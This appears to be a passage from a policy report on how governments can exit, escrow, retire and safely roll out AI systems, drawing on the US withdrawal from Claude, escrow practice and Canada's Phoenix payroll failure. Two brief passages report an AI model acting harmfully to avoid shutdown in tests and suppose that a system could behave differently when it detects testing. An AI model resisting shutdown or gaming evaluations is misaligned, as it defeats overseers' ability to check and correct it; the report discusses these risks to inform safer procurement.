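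The EU model clauses for buying AI address some issues the Data Act leaves open, including rights over the datasets and their handover to the public body. They are not a complete contract, so the buyer has to attach them to one that covers payment, liability and termination. A European agency would do best to combine them with an exit schedule like the UK's.

### The US withdrawal from Claude

The US government's sudden decision to leave Anthropic in 2026 shows what dropping an AI supplier involves. Anthropic had won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, before M-25-22 took effect. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its model Claude was the first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, on the government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the military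 be able to use commercial models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations failed.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the phase-out. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he announced the order about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for the company to back down. Soon after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) adds that Hegseth gave the company the same six months to hand over its services to another provider. A good exit clause would have set the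 notice period and the duty of continued service in advance, but the government announced both on social media after relations had broken down.

#### Agencies that moved within days

Civilian agencies acted before the six months had passed. The table draws on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, an account from the first days after the order, and on Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*.

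| Agency | Use of Claude | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and began testing xAI's |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries, drafting and decision support | Stopped shortly after the announcement |
| State | One of several models behind an internal chatbot | Began removing Claude from the chatbot |
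| Health and Human Services | General tool for staff | Switched off access, leaving ChatGPT and Gemini available |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Promised to meet the six-month limit |

Treasury's spokesman said the migration "proceeded easily". Programmers can give the same code to another company's assistant and quickly notice if the result is worse. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started and expected no effect on its functions. A person with knowledge of the State Department's chatbot told FedScoop that the order vindicated the decision to build it on several models. NASA had no obvious alternative for its two chatbots, but one was a pilot and the other had not yet launched.

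Switching off staff access to Claude was easier than finding the other systems that depended on Anthropic. After the Department of Health and Human Services had ended staff access, it told the technology chiefs of its divisions to identify those systems and possible replacements. An exit plan should already have contained that inventory. Some dependencies were indirect. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI used Claude through Amazon's cloud. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found Claude or Anthropic in about half. It considered that almost certainly an undercount, because an agency may list a tool under its vendor's name.

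Staff also need a way to save their work because access can end immediately. A contract may give the agency 30 days to retrieve its data, but this doesn't help an employee who is suddenly locked out of an account that holds the only copies of their drafts and instructions. Agencies can avoid the problem by storing this material in their own systems from the start.

#### The Pentagon's slower migration

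The Pentagon found a new supplier much faster than it could replace Anthropic's products. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. But in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Users warned that the replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

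Users caused some of the delay. A Reuters report of 19 March, carried by the radio station WDEZ, describes military users who thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were stalling, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. An exit plan has to allow for this reluctance, especially when staff suspect that the order is temporary.

The courts gave them grounds for doubt. Judge Rita Lin in California halted the government's measures while the case proceeded, and on 27 August ruled that the government-wide ban and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic were unlawful retaliation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld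 the designation by two votes to one in a parallel challenge. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. In October, 17 former officials urged the full court to rehear the case.

Lin's remark about choosing a supplier may matter more to contract designers than either outcome. The litigation concerned a ban and a security designation that went well beyond ending a contract. An agency that only uses an agreed right to terminate is more likely to complete its exit without a court changing the instructions halfway.

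Vincent reported that on 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and more than a month after Hegseth's end-of-August deadline. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of the BBC's report, notes that nobody had officially explained the delay, but attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

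Accounts conflict on the most important of those systems, Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses military intelligence. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, but Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline. They may be referring to different parts of the platform, but because they disagree, outsiders cannot tell how long the hardest migration took.

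#### What the episode tested

The withdrawal is good evidence that a government can change AI suppliers. Switching took days where staff used Claude as a separate assistant and had other models available. It took about seven months where the military had built Claude into larger systems, which was still less than half the time some users had predicted. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. By the end of August, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

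However, the conditions were favourable. Anthropic was solvent, the Pentagon could keep using Claude during the move, and at least three large companies wanted the work.

The evidence on quality is also weak. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but Michael was the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so had an interest in the move succeeding. The users in the March report held the opposite view. Neither side published a comparison on the same tasks. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, mainly because the government's portal did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. A new model as capable as the old one can therefore be less useful if the agency has not rebuilt its connections to other systems.

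None of these accounts describes an agency giving the work back to people. Treasury's engineers switched from one coding assistant to others, health officials kept two rival chatbots, and the Pentagon replaced one company's models with those of its competitors. The civilian uses that agencies disclosed mostly helped current staff write, summarise or code. The hypothetical benefits agency has let go 340 of its 400 caseworkers, so the withdrawal from Claude offers no evidence of how quickly that agency could decide claims without AI.

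## Source code escrow and its equivalent for AI

An exit clause is of little use once the supplier is bankrupt and its engineers have left. The agency then needs the supplier's materials and permission to use them. *Escrow* is meant for this case. The supplier deposits its materials with a neutral third party, which gives them to the agency if a stated event, the *release condition*, occurs.

Escrow developed around source code, the version of a program that programmers read and edit. Customers usually get only object code, which a computer can run but people cannot easily change. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe. An agency without the source code can keep its claims software running for a while, but it can't fix a fault or adapt the software to a new law.

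Clarke (1994), in *When Your Software Supplier Lets You Down*, explains why a customer cannot simply ask for the code after its supplier collapses. The receiver, who sells the failed company's assets, takes the code and looks for the highest bidder, and this search can take months or years. Often nobody can find the code.

### How escrow works

A source code escrow agreement has three parties: the supplier, the customer and an escrow agent who stores the deposit. Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, publishes a model clause in *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements*. Under this clause, the supplier hires the agent and must give the public body a signed escrow agreement before the main contract takes effect. The deposit contains the source code, a list of every tool needed to build and run it, and documentation good enough for someone else to maintain the software without the supplier's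 help.

Suppliers change their software, so they must update the deposit. According to SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a guide to negotiating escrow, a supplier may offer to do this only on request and at most once a year. The customer should ask for every new version to be deposited automatically. SCL also suggests keeping the previous version in escrow in case the latest one contains errors.

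VITA's release conditions include bankruptcy, ceasing normal business, breach of contract, and 60 days without the promised support. A customer can ask to add earlier warning signs, such as the loss of key engineers or the supplier's cash falling below a set amount. ASIS's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes the usual procedure. The customer asks the agent for the deposit, and the agent notifies the supplier and releases the material if the supplier does not object. An objection can delay the release, so SCL advises limiting objections to genuine disputes and agreeing on a quick way to settle them.

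These periods are far too long for urgent benefits. If the hypothetical benefits agency had only its 60 caseworkers and waited 60 days for a release, about 73,000 claims would be undecided by the time anyone opened the deposit. Escrow can therefore support a long-term replacement, but the agency needs another way to decide claims in the first weeks.

Bankruptcy is a risky condition for releasing escrowed code in the United States. Raymond quotes lawyers who warned in the 1980s that bankruptcy law voids clauses triggered by bankruptcy itself, and advised tying release to an observable failure, such as the end of maintenance. Congress gave customers more protection in 1988, and *Source code escrow*, a chapter of VITA's procurement manual, notes that the Bankruptcy Code allows an escrow agreement attached to a software licence to be enforced. An agency should still list loss of support as a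 separate condition, as VITA's clause does.

An agency that holds the code still needs the right to use it, so VITA's clause grants a permanent, royalty-free licence that takes effect on release and lets the agency show the code to another support company. Without permission to share the code, an agency with no programmers of its own would get little from the deposit.

VITA puts the usual escrow fee at $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Its model clause requires the supplier to pay, but VITA acknowledges in its guidance that the agency normally ends up paying. It can be safer for the agency to pay, because a supplier in financial trouble may stop paying the escrow agent just when the agency needs the deposit.

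### Checking that the deposit works

An agent who only stores a sealed package does not know whether it contains the right program. VITA's clause requires the agent to test each deposit within 30 days and report the results in writing within another ten working days. The tests become steadily more demanding:

| Test | What the agent does | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Opens the files, scans for viruses and checks that it holds any decryption keys | Damaged or locked files |
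| Inventory and analysis | Looks for build instructions and everything needed to recreate the development setup | Missing components |
| Compile | Recreates that setup and builds the program | Instructions that only the original team can follow |
| Binary comparison | Compares the result with the program the agency is running | An outdated deposit |
| Full usability | Runs the rebuilt program in the agency's required environment | Software that builds but does not work there |
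| Final operability | Demonstrates the working software | Remaining faults in use |

If a test fails, the agent and supplier must correct the deposit and repeat the test. Overly and Karlyn's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* recommends charging the supplier for failed tests, which gives it a reason to deposit complete material the first time.

Nobody independent seems to have measured how often deposits are defective. The figures in circulation come from Iron Mountain, an escrow firm that also sold verification, and they vary. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* reports that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Escode's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report* gives a figure of more than 76% for deposits that customers sent to Iron Mountain for analysis, and Iron Mountain's *Product Profile*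 cites unnamed studies for a range of 80% to 90%. A firm that sells testing benefits from high figures, and customers may be more likely to order tests when they already have doubts. The figures are a reason to test deposits, but an agency can't use them to estimate how likely its own deposit is to fail.

### North Carolina's voting machines

The best-documented public dispute over escrow concerns voting machines in North Carolina. In the 2004 election, the machines accepted more ballots than their memory could hold and lost more than 4,000 votes. The state then passed a law requiring suppliers to deposit in escrow all software relevant to how a voting system works. The current version of the law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Voting systems*, also requires the supplier's chief executive to swear that the deposit matches the software in use. Wilful violation is a felony, and the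 elections board can add a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

Diebold, whose machines were in use in about 20 counties, asked a court in November 2005 for protection from the law, arguing that it could not hand over other companies' code that its machines contained. A judge refused, but the elections board certified Diebold on 1 December. *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson, 2005) reports that the board met the objection by requiring suppliers only to say where companies such as Microsoft and Adobe had placed their own code in escrow.

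The digital-rights group EFF, which had opposed Diebold in court, sued the board over the certification and lost its motion. Despite the compromise, Diebold still withdrew from the state within weeks because it had not deposited its code. It offered to help the state revise the law. Its competitor ES&S said it would comply.

The North Carolina case is evidence that a legislature can require escrow from companies that sell to government, and that a supplier may leave rather than comply. The state could do without Diebold because another company wanted the business. But the deposited code was meant for officials and party chairs to inspect for security flaws, so the case did not test whether a government could use a deposit to restore a service.

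There appears to be no published case of a public body doing that. Escode's *The Case for Technology Escrow* describes releases to unnamed private customers, including a publishing company whose software developer had run out of money. Escode is an escrow firm and selected these cases itself, and they offer little evidence about a service with thousands of claimants waiting.

### Is escrow worth having?

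Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, doubts that escrow is necessary, because escrowed code is rarely released, the protected software has a short life, and open-source programs give customers the code without an escrow agent. Mezrich also criticises agents' contracts for weak terms on confidentiality and liability. A customer may have little claim against an agent that loses the deposit.

Clarke had already answered part of this argument by noting that suppliers withdraw products and lose their specialists more often than they go bankrupt, so customers may need the code even when the supplier survives. Clarke accepts that an unchecked deposit may be useless and so recommends inspection. Regular verification deals with missing and outdated material, but it cannot make releases from escrow more common or create a team that understands the code. The law firm Finnegan warns that after a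 US bankruptcy court ends a licence agreement, the customer may keep the code and still be unable to maintain the software without the supplier.

The cost of full verification is a stronger objection to escrow than its rare use, because the escrow agent has to rebuild and run the system after every important change. Rare use matters little when the fee is $2,000 a year and the software decides half a million claims. Escrow makes the most sense when the supplier wrote the software for the agency, the software is hard to replace, and other programmers could realistically take it over.

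An agency may also be able to avoid escrow by getting its own copy of the source code. *Acquisition of other than commercial computer software*, guidance for US defence buyers, treats escrow as one alternative to delivery of the code, useful when delivery or access is not feasible or cost-effective. An agency that already holds a copy does not have to meet a release condition or deal with a supplier's objection to release.

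### What an AI deposit would need

Many suppliers now run software on their own computers and give customers access over the internet. *Contract Corner* (2017), advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis on escrow for such services, notes that customers regard hosting and support as much of what they pay for, and that a release of source code supplies neither. Escrow firms have responded by depositing the whole running environment. The brochure *Software Escrow for a SaaS World* offers a quarterly test on an empty cloud account and 90 days of operation after a release. That would be enough time for the benefits agency to start replacing its system, but it needs a year to buy and connect a new one.

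An AI system needs still more. Its behaviour depends on *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and on several components around them:

| What the agency needs | Purpose | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Produce the system's answers | The deposit predates the last round of tuning |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and handles requests | It requires a particular chip or software version |
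| System instructions | Apply local rules and set the form of the answer | The supplier changed them after the deposit |
| Safety filters | Block or alter some requests and answers | They run separately, under another company's licence |
| Tests | Show that the restored system decides as before | They omit rare or newly introduced claim types |
| Computing capacity | Runs the model at the required volume | Nobody has reserved it |
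| People | Install, check and repair the system | They worked for the failed supplier |

The agency cannot put computing capacity or people into escrow, so it has to reserve computers through a separate contract and either train its own staff or pay another company to be ready. If one server takes two minutes to decide a claim, the benefits agency's 10,000 weekly claims need 333 hours of computing, and two servers running day and night would barely keep up. With a third server, the agency could decide about 15,000 claims a week and clear a one-week backlog in two weeks.

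Tests designed for source code are also poorly suited to model weights. Engineers can run weights and train them further, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, and recreating them from the training data could cost as much as the original training. The escrow agent has to load the deposited weights on clean machines and run the agency's test claims instead of compiling the model. The same model can word an answer differently each time, so the agent should compare decisions and error rates.

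The filters need a separate test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how AI companies change their models, notes that Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026 with unchanged weights but a new safety filter. An agency that restored only the weights might get a system that answers requests it used to refuse, or refuses requests it used to answer.

Escrow firms already advertise such deposits. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* includes models, tuning data and prompts in the deposit. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* emphasises the prompts and workflows that customers build around a model, and uses the example of Builder.ai, a company once valued at $1.5 billion that became insolvent in 2025. Both are sales pages, so they are evidence that AI escrow is on offer, but not that anyone has used it to restore a public service.

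### Open-weight and closed models

Whether a useful deposit is possible depends mostly on who controls the model. Suppose the benefits agency's supplier takes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and tunes it on the agency's past decisions. The supplier can then hand over a complete working system if the model's licence allows it. The agency should take a copy of the tuned weights at every update and use escrow only for software the supplier refuses to deliver. Facchini points out that an organisation that runs such a model itself also decides when the model changes.

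If the supplier's software sends each claim over the internet to another company's closed model, the supplier can deposit its own instructions, tests and connections, but it has no right to deposit the model. Diebold had the same problem with other companies' code. North Carolina's compromise would help only if the model's developer had made a deposit that the agency could claim. VITA's experience suggests that this is unlikely. Its *Software access, ownership and license issues that may arise* reports that large contractors are less willing than small ones to agree to escrow, and that escrow is usually unsuitable for standard packaged software.

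A deposit can still be useful with a closed model. If the supplier fails but the model's developer stays in business, the agency can open its own account with the developer and reconnect the deposited software. If the developer fails or withdraws the model, the agency has to adapt all of that software to a different model.

Tuning a closed model does not give the agency control of it. OpenAI shuts down tuned versions on the same date as the base model, leaving the agency with only its tuning data.

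### Model retirement

A customer of a closed model is much more likely to face the model's retirement than its vendor's bankruptcy. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, after which requests to that model fail. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did so on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the model's name. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* (2026) counted 29 models due to stop working on Microsoft's platform within eight weeks, 20 of them with no listed replacement.

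OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Facchini compared such promises with practice in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at Mistral, and found that both companies had given three months' notice instead of six. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. They were public standard terms, so a government may be able to negotiate better ones.

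Companies can also replace a model without changing its name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. Google disclosed the change in its changelog, but the model's responses do not show that it happened.

A replacement model from the same company may treat people differently than its predecessor did. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded graduates of elite universities about 7 percentage points more often than others. With its successor, tested a year later, the gap was about 33 points. A benefits agency therefore has to repeat its tests for unfair refusals before a replacement takes effect, and 60 days leaves little time for that.

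Retirement can also remove a fallback. An agency can return to an earlier version of a closed model only until the developer retires it, so the agency should check the retirement dates of its reserve models as well as the one it uses.

### Promises to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper, so the company can keep the option of bringing a model back.

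The promise protects against permanent loss but does not give a customer access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* covers the first model to go through the full process. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available as an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that Anthropic made no similar commitment for later models.

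The promise also lasts only for the company's lifetime, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, so it would end when an agency needed it most. thezvi proposes that others should be able to take over the weights afterwards. For a government, that would mean naming the new holder in advance, funding the storage, and agreeing who may run the model.

### Theft and recall

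Developers have good reasons to refuse to deposit weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. A thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the model widely. Every deposit adds another copy to protect, and an escrow agent that charges $2,000 a year is unlikely to protect it as well as a frontier laboratory would.

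The danger grows when someone runs the model. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that companies often serve models on rented machines in shared data centres, where they control less of the equipment than during training. An agency restoring a service in a hurry would probably rent such machines too. Encryption protects stored weights, but VITA's file test requires the agent to hold the decryption keys. Giving the keys to a separate holder would reduce the risk from a break-in but slow the release.

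A released copy is also harder to recall. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) advises developers to keep enough freedom in their contracts to restrict a model in extraordinary circumstances, and to offer customers a substitute such as an earlier version. The developer cannot switch off or correct a copy on the agency's own computers, so the escrow agreement should require the agency to install safety fixes and should specify who can order the agency to stop using the copy.

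Theft of an open-weight model's original weights hardly matters, because anyone can download them. The tuned version still needs protection, since it may reveal details from the claims used to train it.

### When the model itself is the problem

If the supplier disappears, a working deposit lets the benefits agency restore the same weights, instructions and filters. The system should then decide claims much as it did the week before, which gives the agency time to find a new supplier.

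If the agency withdrew the model because the model misread a rule and refused valid claims, the restored copy would refuse them too. Even with a deposit, it may be unclear whether the agency can lawfully run the model. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the US government forced Anthropic's June 2026 withdrawal without notice to customers, and an agency holding a copy might have needed permission to use it.

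A deposited copy of a model would also preserve any misaligned aims, and it would run on computers with fewer experts watching. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4 engaged in harmful behaviour to avoid being shut down in fictional tests where it faced replacement and was given no other options.

The agency may still want the faulty model for an investigation. Engineers could run old claims through an isolated copy to find which families the model wrongly refused, while caseworkers or simpler software decide new claims.

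## Staged rollout, pilots and parallel running

An agency should look for faults in an AI system before it gives up its old way of working. In a staged rollout, the AI system takes over the work in steps, and at each step someone decides whether the evidence justifies the next one. Stopping early causes little disruption because the people who did the work before are still there.

### The stages and who may refuse

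Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency still has all 400 caseworkers and wants an AI system to take over its 10,000 weekly claims.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency must show before going on | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without effect | The system decides copies of real claims, and nobody acts on the results | It copes with real documents, and engineers have fixed the serious errors they found | Head of claims |
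| Pilot in one office | The system's decisions take effect there once a caseworker approves each one | Letters, payments and appeals work, and caseworkers catch wrong decisions | The office's manager |
| Parallel running | Caseworkers and the system decide the same claims in every office, and only the caseworkers' decisions take effect | Serious errors are below an agreed limit for each important type of claim | An independent reviewer |
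| Growing share | The system alone decides 5% of claims, then 20%, then 50% | Its claims lead to no more successful appeals or late payments than the caseworkers' claims | The reviewer or the head of claims |
| Cutover | The system decides all claims, and the caseworkers stop but stay available | A year of acceptable results and a tested fallback | An auditor outside the project |

After cutover comes the closing of the old way of working, when the agency lets caseworkers go and switches off the old software.

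*Parallel running* means handling the same cases in both the old and new ways at the same time and comparing the results. Running without effect looks similar, but its purpose is to find faults, and engineers change the system every time they find one. They have to stop changing it before parallel running starts, or the results will come from a mixture of versions.

A pilot can reveal problems that a comparison of decisions cannot, such as a confusing letter that makes hundreds of claimants phone the office. Its main danger is that busy caseworkers approve every decision the AI makes. The agency can check for this by slipping in invented claims with wrong decisions and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

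As the system takes on a growing share of claims, the agency should choose those claims at random. If the system gets the easy ones, fewer of its decisions will be overturned on appeal than the caseworkers' decisions, even if it is worse at the job.

The people entitled to refuse further rollout need to see the raw results, and their bonuses should not depend on the launch date. Their refusal should be enough to stop the rollout. Otherwise they can only lobby, as doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs did in October 2026 over a new health record system that the department was introducing site by site. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that their association wanted independent safety reviews and fixes at the sites already using the system before it was introduced at others.

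Closing the old process needs the strongest evidence because it is the hardest step to undo. A year of results would include the winter peak, the annual change in benefit rates and probably a model update. It would also give early mistakes time to appear. If appeals take six months, an agency that closes the old process after three will do so before it learns of the first wrong refusals. The agency can also close it in stages, releasing some caseworkers after each good quarter until it reaches the number its fallback requires.

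### What a clean parallel run proves

Suppose the parallel run finds no serious errors in n claims. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the agency may have been lucky. If the true rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean claims, the agency can rule out error rates above about 1%, and with 3,000, rates above about 0.1%. At 10,000 claims a week, 0.1% would mean ten serious errors a week, or 520 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many serious errors caseworkers make, so the run should measure those too.

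A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agency then needs about 4,700 claims to bring the bound down to 0.1%. It must not keep discarding results and restarting the test until a run has no serious errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing one 3,000-claim test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

The formula also assumes that someone notices every serious error. Parallel running reveals errors when the system and the caseworker disagree, but it misses those where both misapply a rule in the same way. If the comparison detects only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to 6/n. Specialists should therefore re-examine a random sample of the claims on which the two agreed.

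With 400 caseworkers, the agency decides 3,000 claims in less than two working days. But a sample from two days in June would reveal little about winter claims, and claims from one office may all share the same local problem. The agency should spread the sample over several months and all its offices.

### Where the calculation fails

An overall error rate can hide frequent errors in a rare type of case. Suppose one claim in 1,000 comes from someone who has fled a violent partner and has no papers. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three such claims. If the system decides all three correctly, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 63% on the error rate for these claims. The agency would need 300 of them, all decided correctly, to bring the bound down to 1%, which would take 30 weeks if ten arrived each week. It can reach 300 sooner by using archived cases, or it can leave these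 claims with people.

The bound applies only to the version the agency tested. When the supplier replaces the model, n resets to zero. Repeating the test is easy while 400 caseworkers still decide every claim. Once only 60 remain, deciding 3,000 claims for comparison would take all of them two weeks. Running past claims through the new model takes less work, but those claims won't reflect recent changes in the rules or in who applies.

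Even a large pilot can mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system might learn in training to treat tests differently. It could recognise test claims if they arrived in overnight batches or lacked a payment reference. The agency should make test claims look exactly like live ones and keep checking a random sample of decisions after cutover. These measures would still miss a system that behaved well until the caseworkers had left.

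### A government AI pilot: sorting consultation responses

In 2025, the UK government tested Consult, an AI tool that sorts the public's answers to government consultations by theme. In its first live trial, Consult processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials compared its themes with their own, and the government reported in May that the two sets were nearly identical.

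The 3/n rule doesn't apply to this result, because "nearly identical" means there were some differences. Their number matters, and so does whether any would have changed a minister's decision. Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read every one closely.

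Sorting responses was a sensible task to trial first, because officials could redo it if the tool failed. The trial is weaker evidence about benefit claims, where a wrong decision can leave a family without money.

### Phoenix: closing the old way first

Canada's federal government dismantled its old way of running payroll before it knew whether the new system, Phoenix, worked. Phoenix was conventional payroll software, but an agency introducing AI has to make the same decisions about testing and staff. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how officials made those decisions for Phoenix. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

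In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, planned to install new software and move the pay work of 46 departments to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The centre's 460 pay advisors and 90 support staff would replace about 1,200 positions. The government expected to save about $70 million a year, starting in the first year.

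In 2012 the contractor, IBM, priced the software at $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and decided not to test some others. They also cut the time between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

#### The staff left before the launch

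The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), a study by the consultancy Goss Gilroy, reports that more than 700 pay advisors received layoff notices in October 2014, effective 1 April 2016. Many found other jobs early, and many did not want to move to the new pay centre in Miramichi. New recruits there could take several years to learn the work. Before the move, each advisor had handled an average of 184 employees' files. The plan assumed 200, rising to 400 once the new pay system, Phoenix, was running, but by July 2015 each advisor at the centre could handle only about 150.

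The department had planned a pilot with Natural Resources Canada to try Phoenix in a real setting while the old system still issued the pay. In June 2015, the executives cancelled it because the software had major defects. Rescheduling it would have delayed the launch, so they went ahead without a pilot. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018) reports that IBM pressed that summer to delay the launch by nine months. An IBM representative testified that managers needed everything in place by April 2016 because the advisors had already received their notices.

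#### Warnings that nobody had to heed

The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for Phoenix's launch. They found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the rest had failed tests, and nobody retested them. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole.

On 11 February 2016, the consultancy Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The project executives did not consider this advice before the first wave began 13 days later. Fourteen departments and agencies had also raised significant concerns, but their heads had no part in the decision. An outside firm reviewed whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives approved its list of interviewees, which contained only project staff. They then told their deputy minister, the department's top official, that everything was ready.

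The department finished a contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem. The plan did not name the people responsible or explain what they would do.

#### Was there a way back?

Officials warned in January 2016 that the department lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system running while it waited. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible, later told the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance, "There quite frankly was not an existing system to stay with." But Jean Goulet, who led the audit, said the old system had run until April for the departments in the second wave, and that a return might have been possible for a while, though the auditors had not checked.

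Even if the department could have gone back, it did not notice the trouble in time to do so. The second wave came eight weeks after the first, but the department took four months to recognise that it had serious pay problems, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017).

By June 2017, unprocessed pay requests at the centre had risen from 95,600 to 494,500, and overpayments and underpayments to employees totalled more than $520 million. About 51% of employees had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. In 2018, the Senate committee put the unplanned cost at about $2.2 billion. An official estimated that taxpayers had spent about $5.1 billion dealing with the errors by June 2025, according to iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025). That is about 73 years of the promised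 savings.

The loss of staff did damage even before Phoenix started. In the year before the launch, as departments transferred their files to the centre, the number of unprocessed requests more than doubled, from about 41,800 to 95,600. Departments that kept their own advisors were better able to cope. Statistics Canada, which kept its advisors, told senators that 20% of its employees had had a pay problem. At Correctional Service Canada, which had laid off its advisors, the figure was more than two-thirds. Part of the gap comes from the prison service's shift work and overtime, which Phoenix handled badly, so the comparison can't show how much the advisors helped.

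### Dayforce: paying for two systems

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (May 2026) attributed Phoenix's failure to underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and the organisation of the work at the same time. The department plans to move about 100 departments and agencies in waves, starting with three in 2027, and to run both systems until every organisation has moved. Alex Benay, the official in charge, told reporters in 2025 that this would cost taxpayers more, but that switching roughly 350,000 people at once would be riskier.

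Dayforce had to pass a formal assessment before the government paid for the next phase. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* gives the scores for the quality of the results:

| What the project had to show | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets the government's requirements | 33% | 90.7% |
| The government can operate it | 33% | 74.9% (insufficient) |
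| Departments can move to it | 14% | 91.8% |
| The full cost is known | 10% | 80% |
| The work becomes simpler | 10% | 91.3% |
| Overall | 100% | 84.6% (adequate) |

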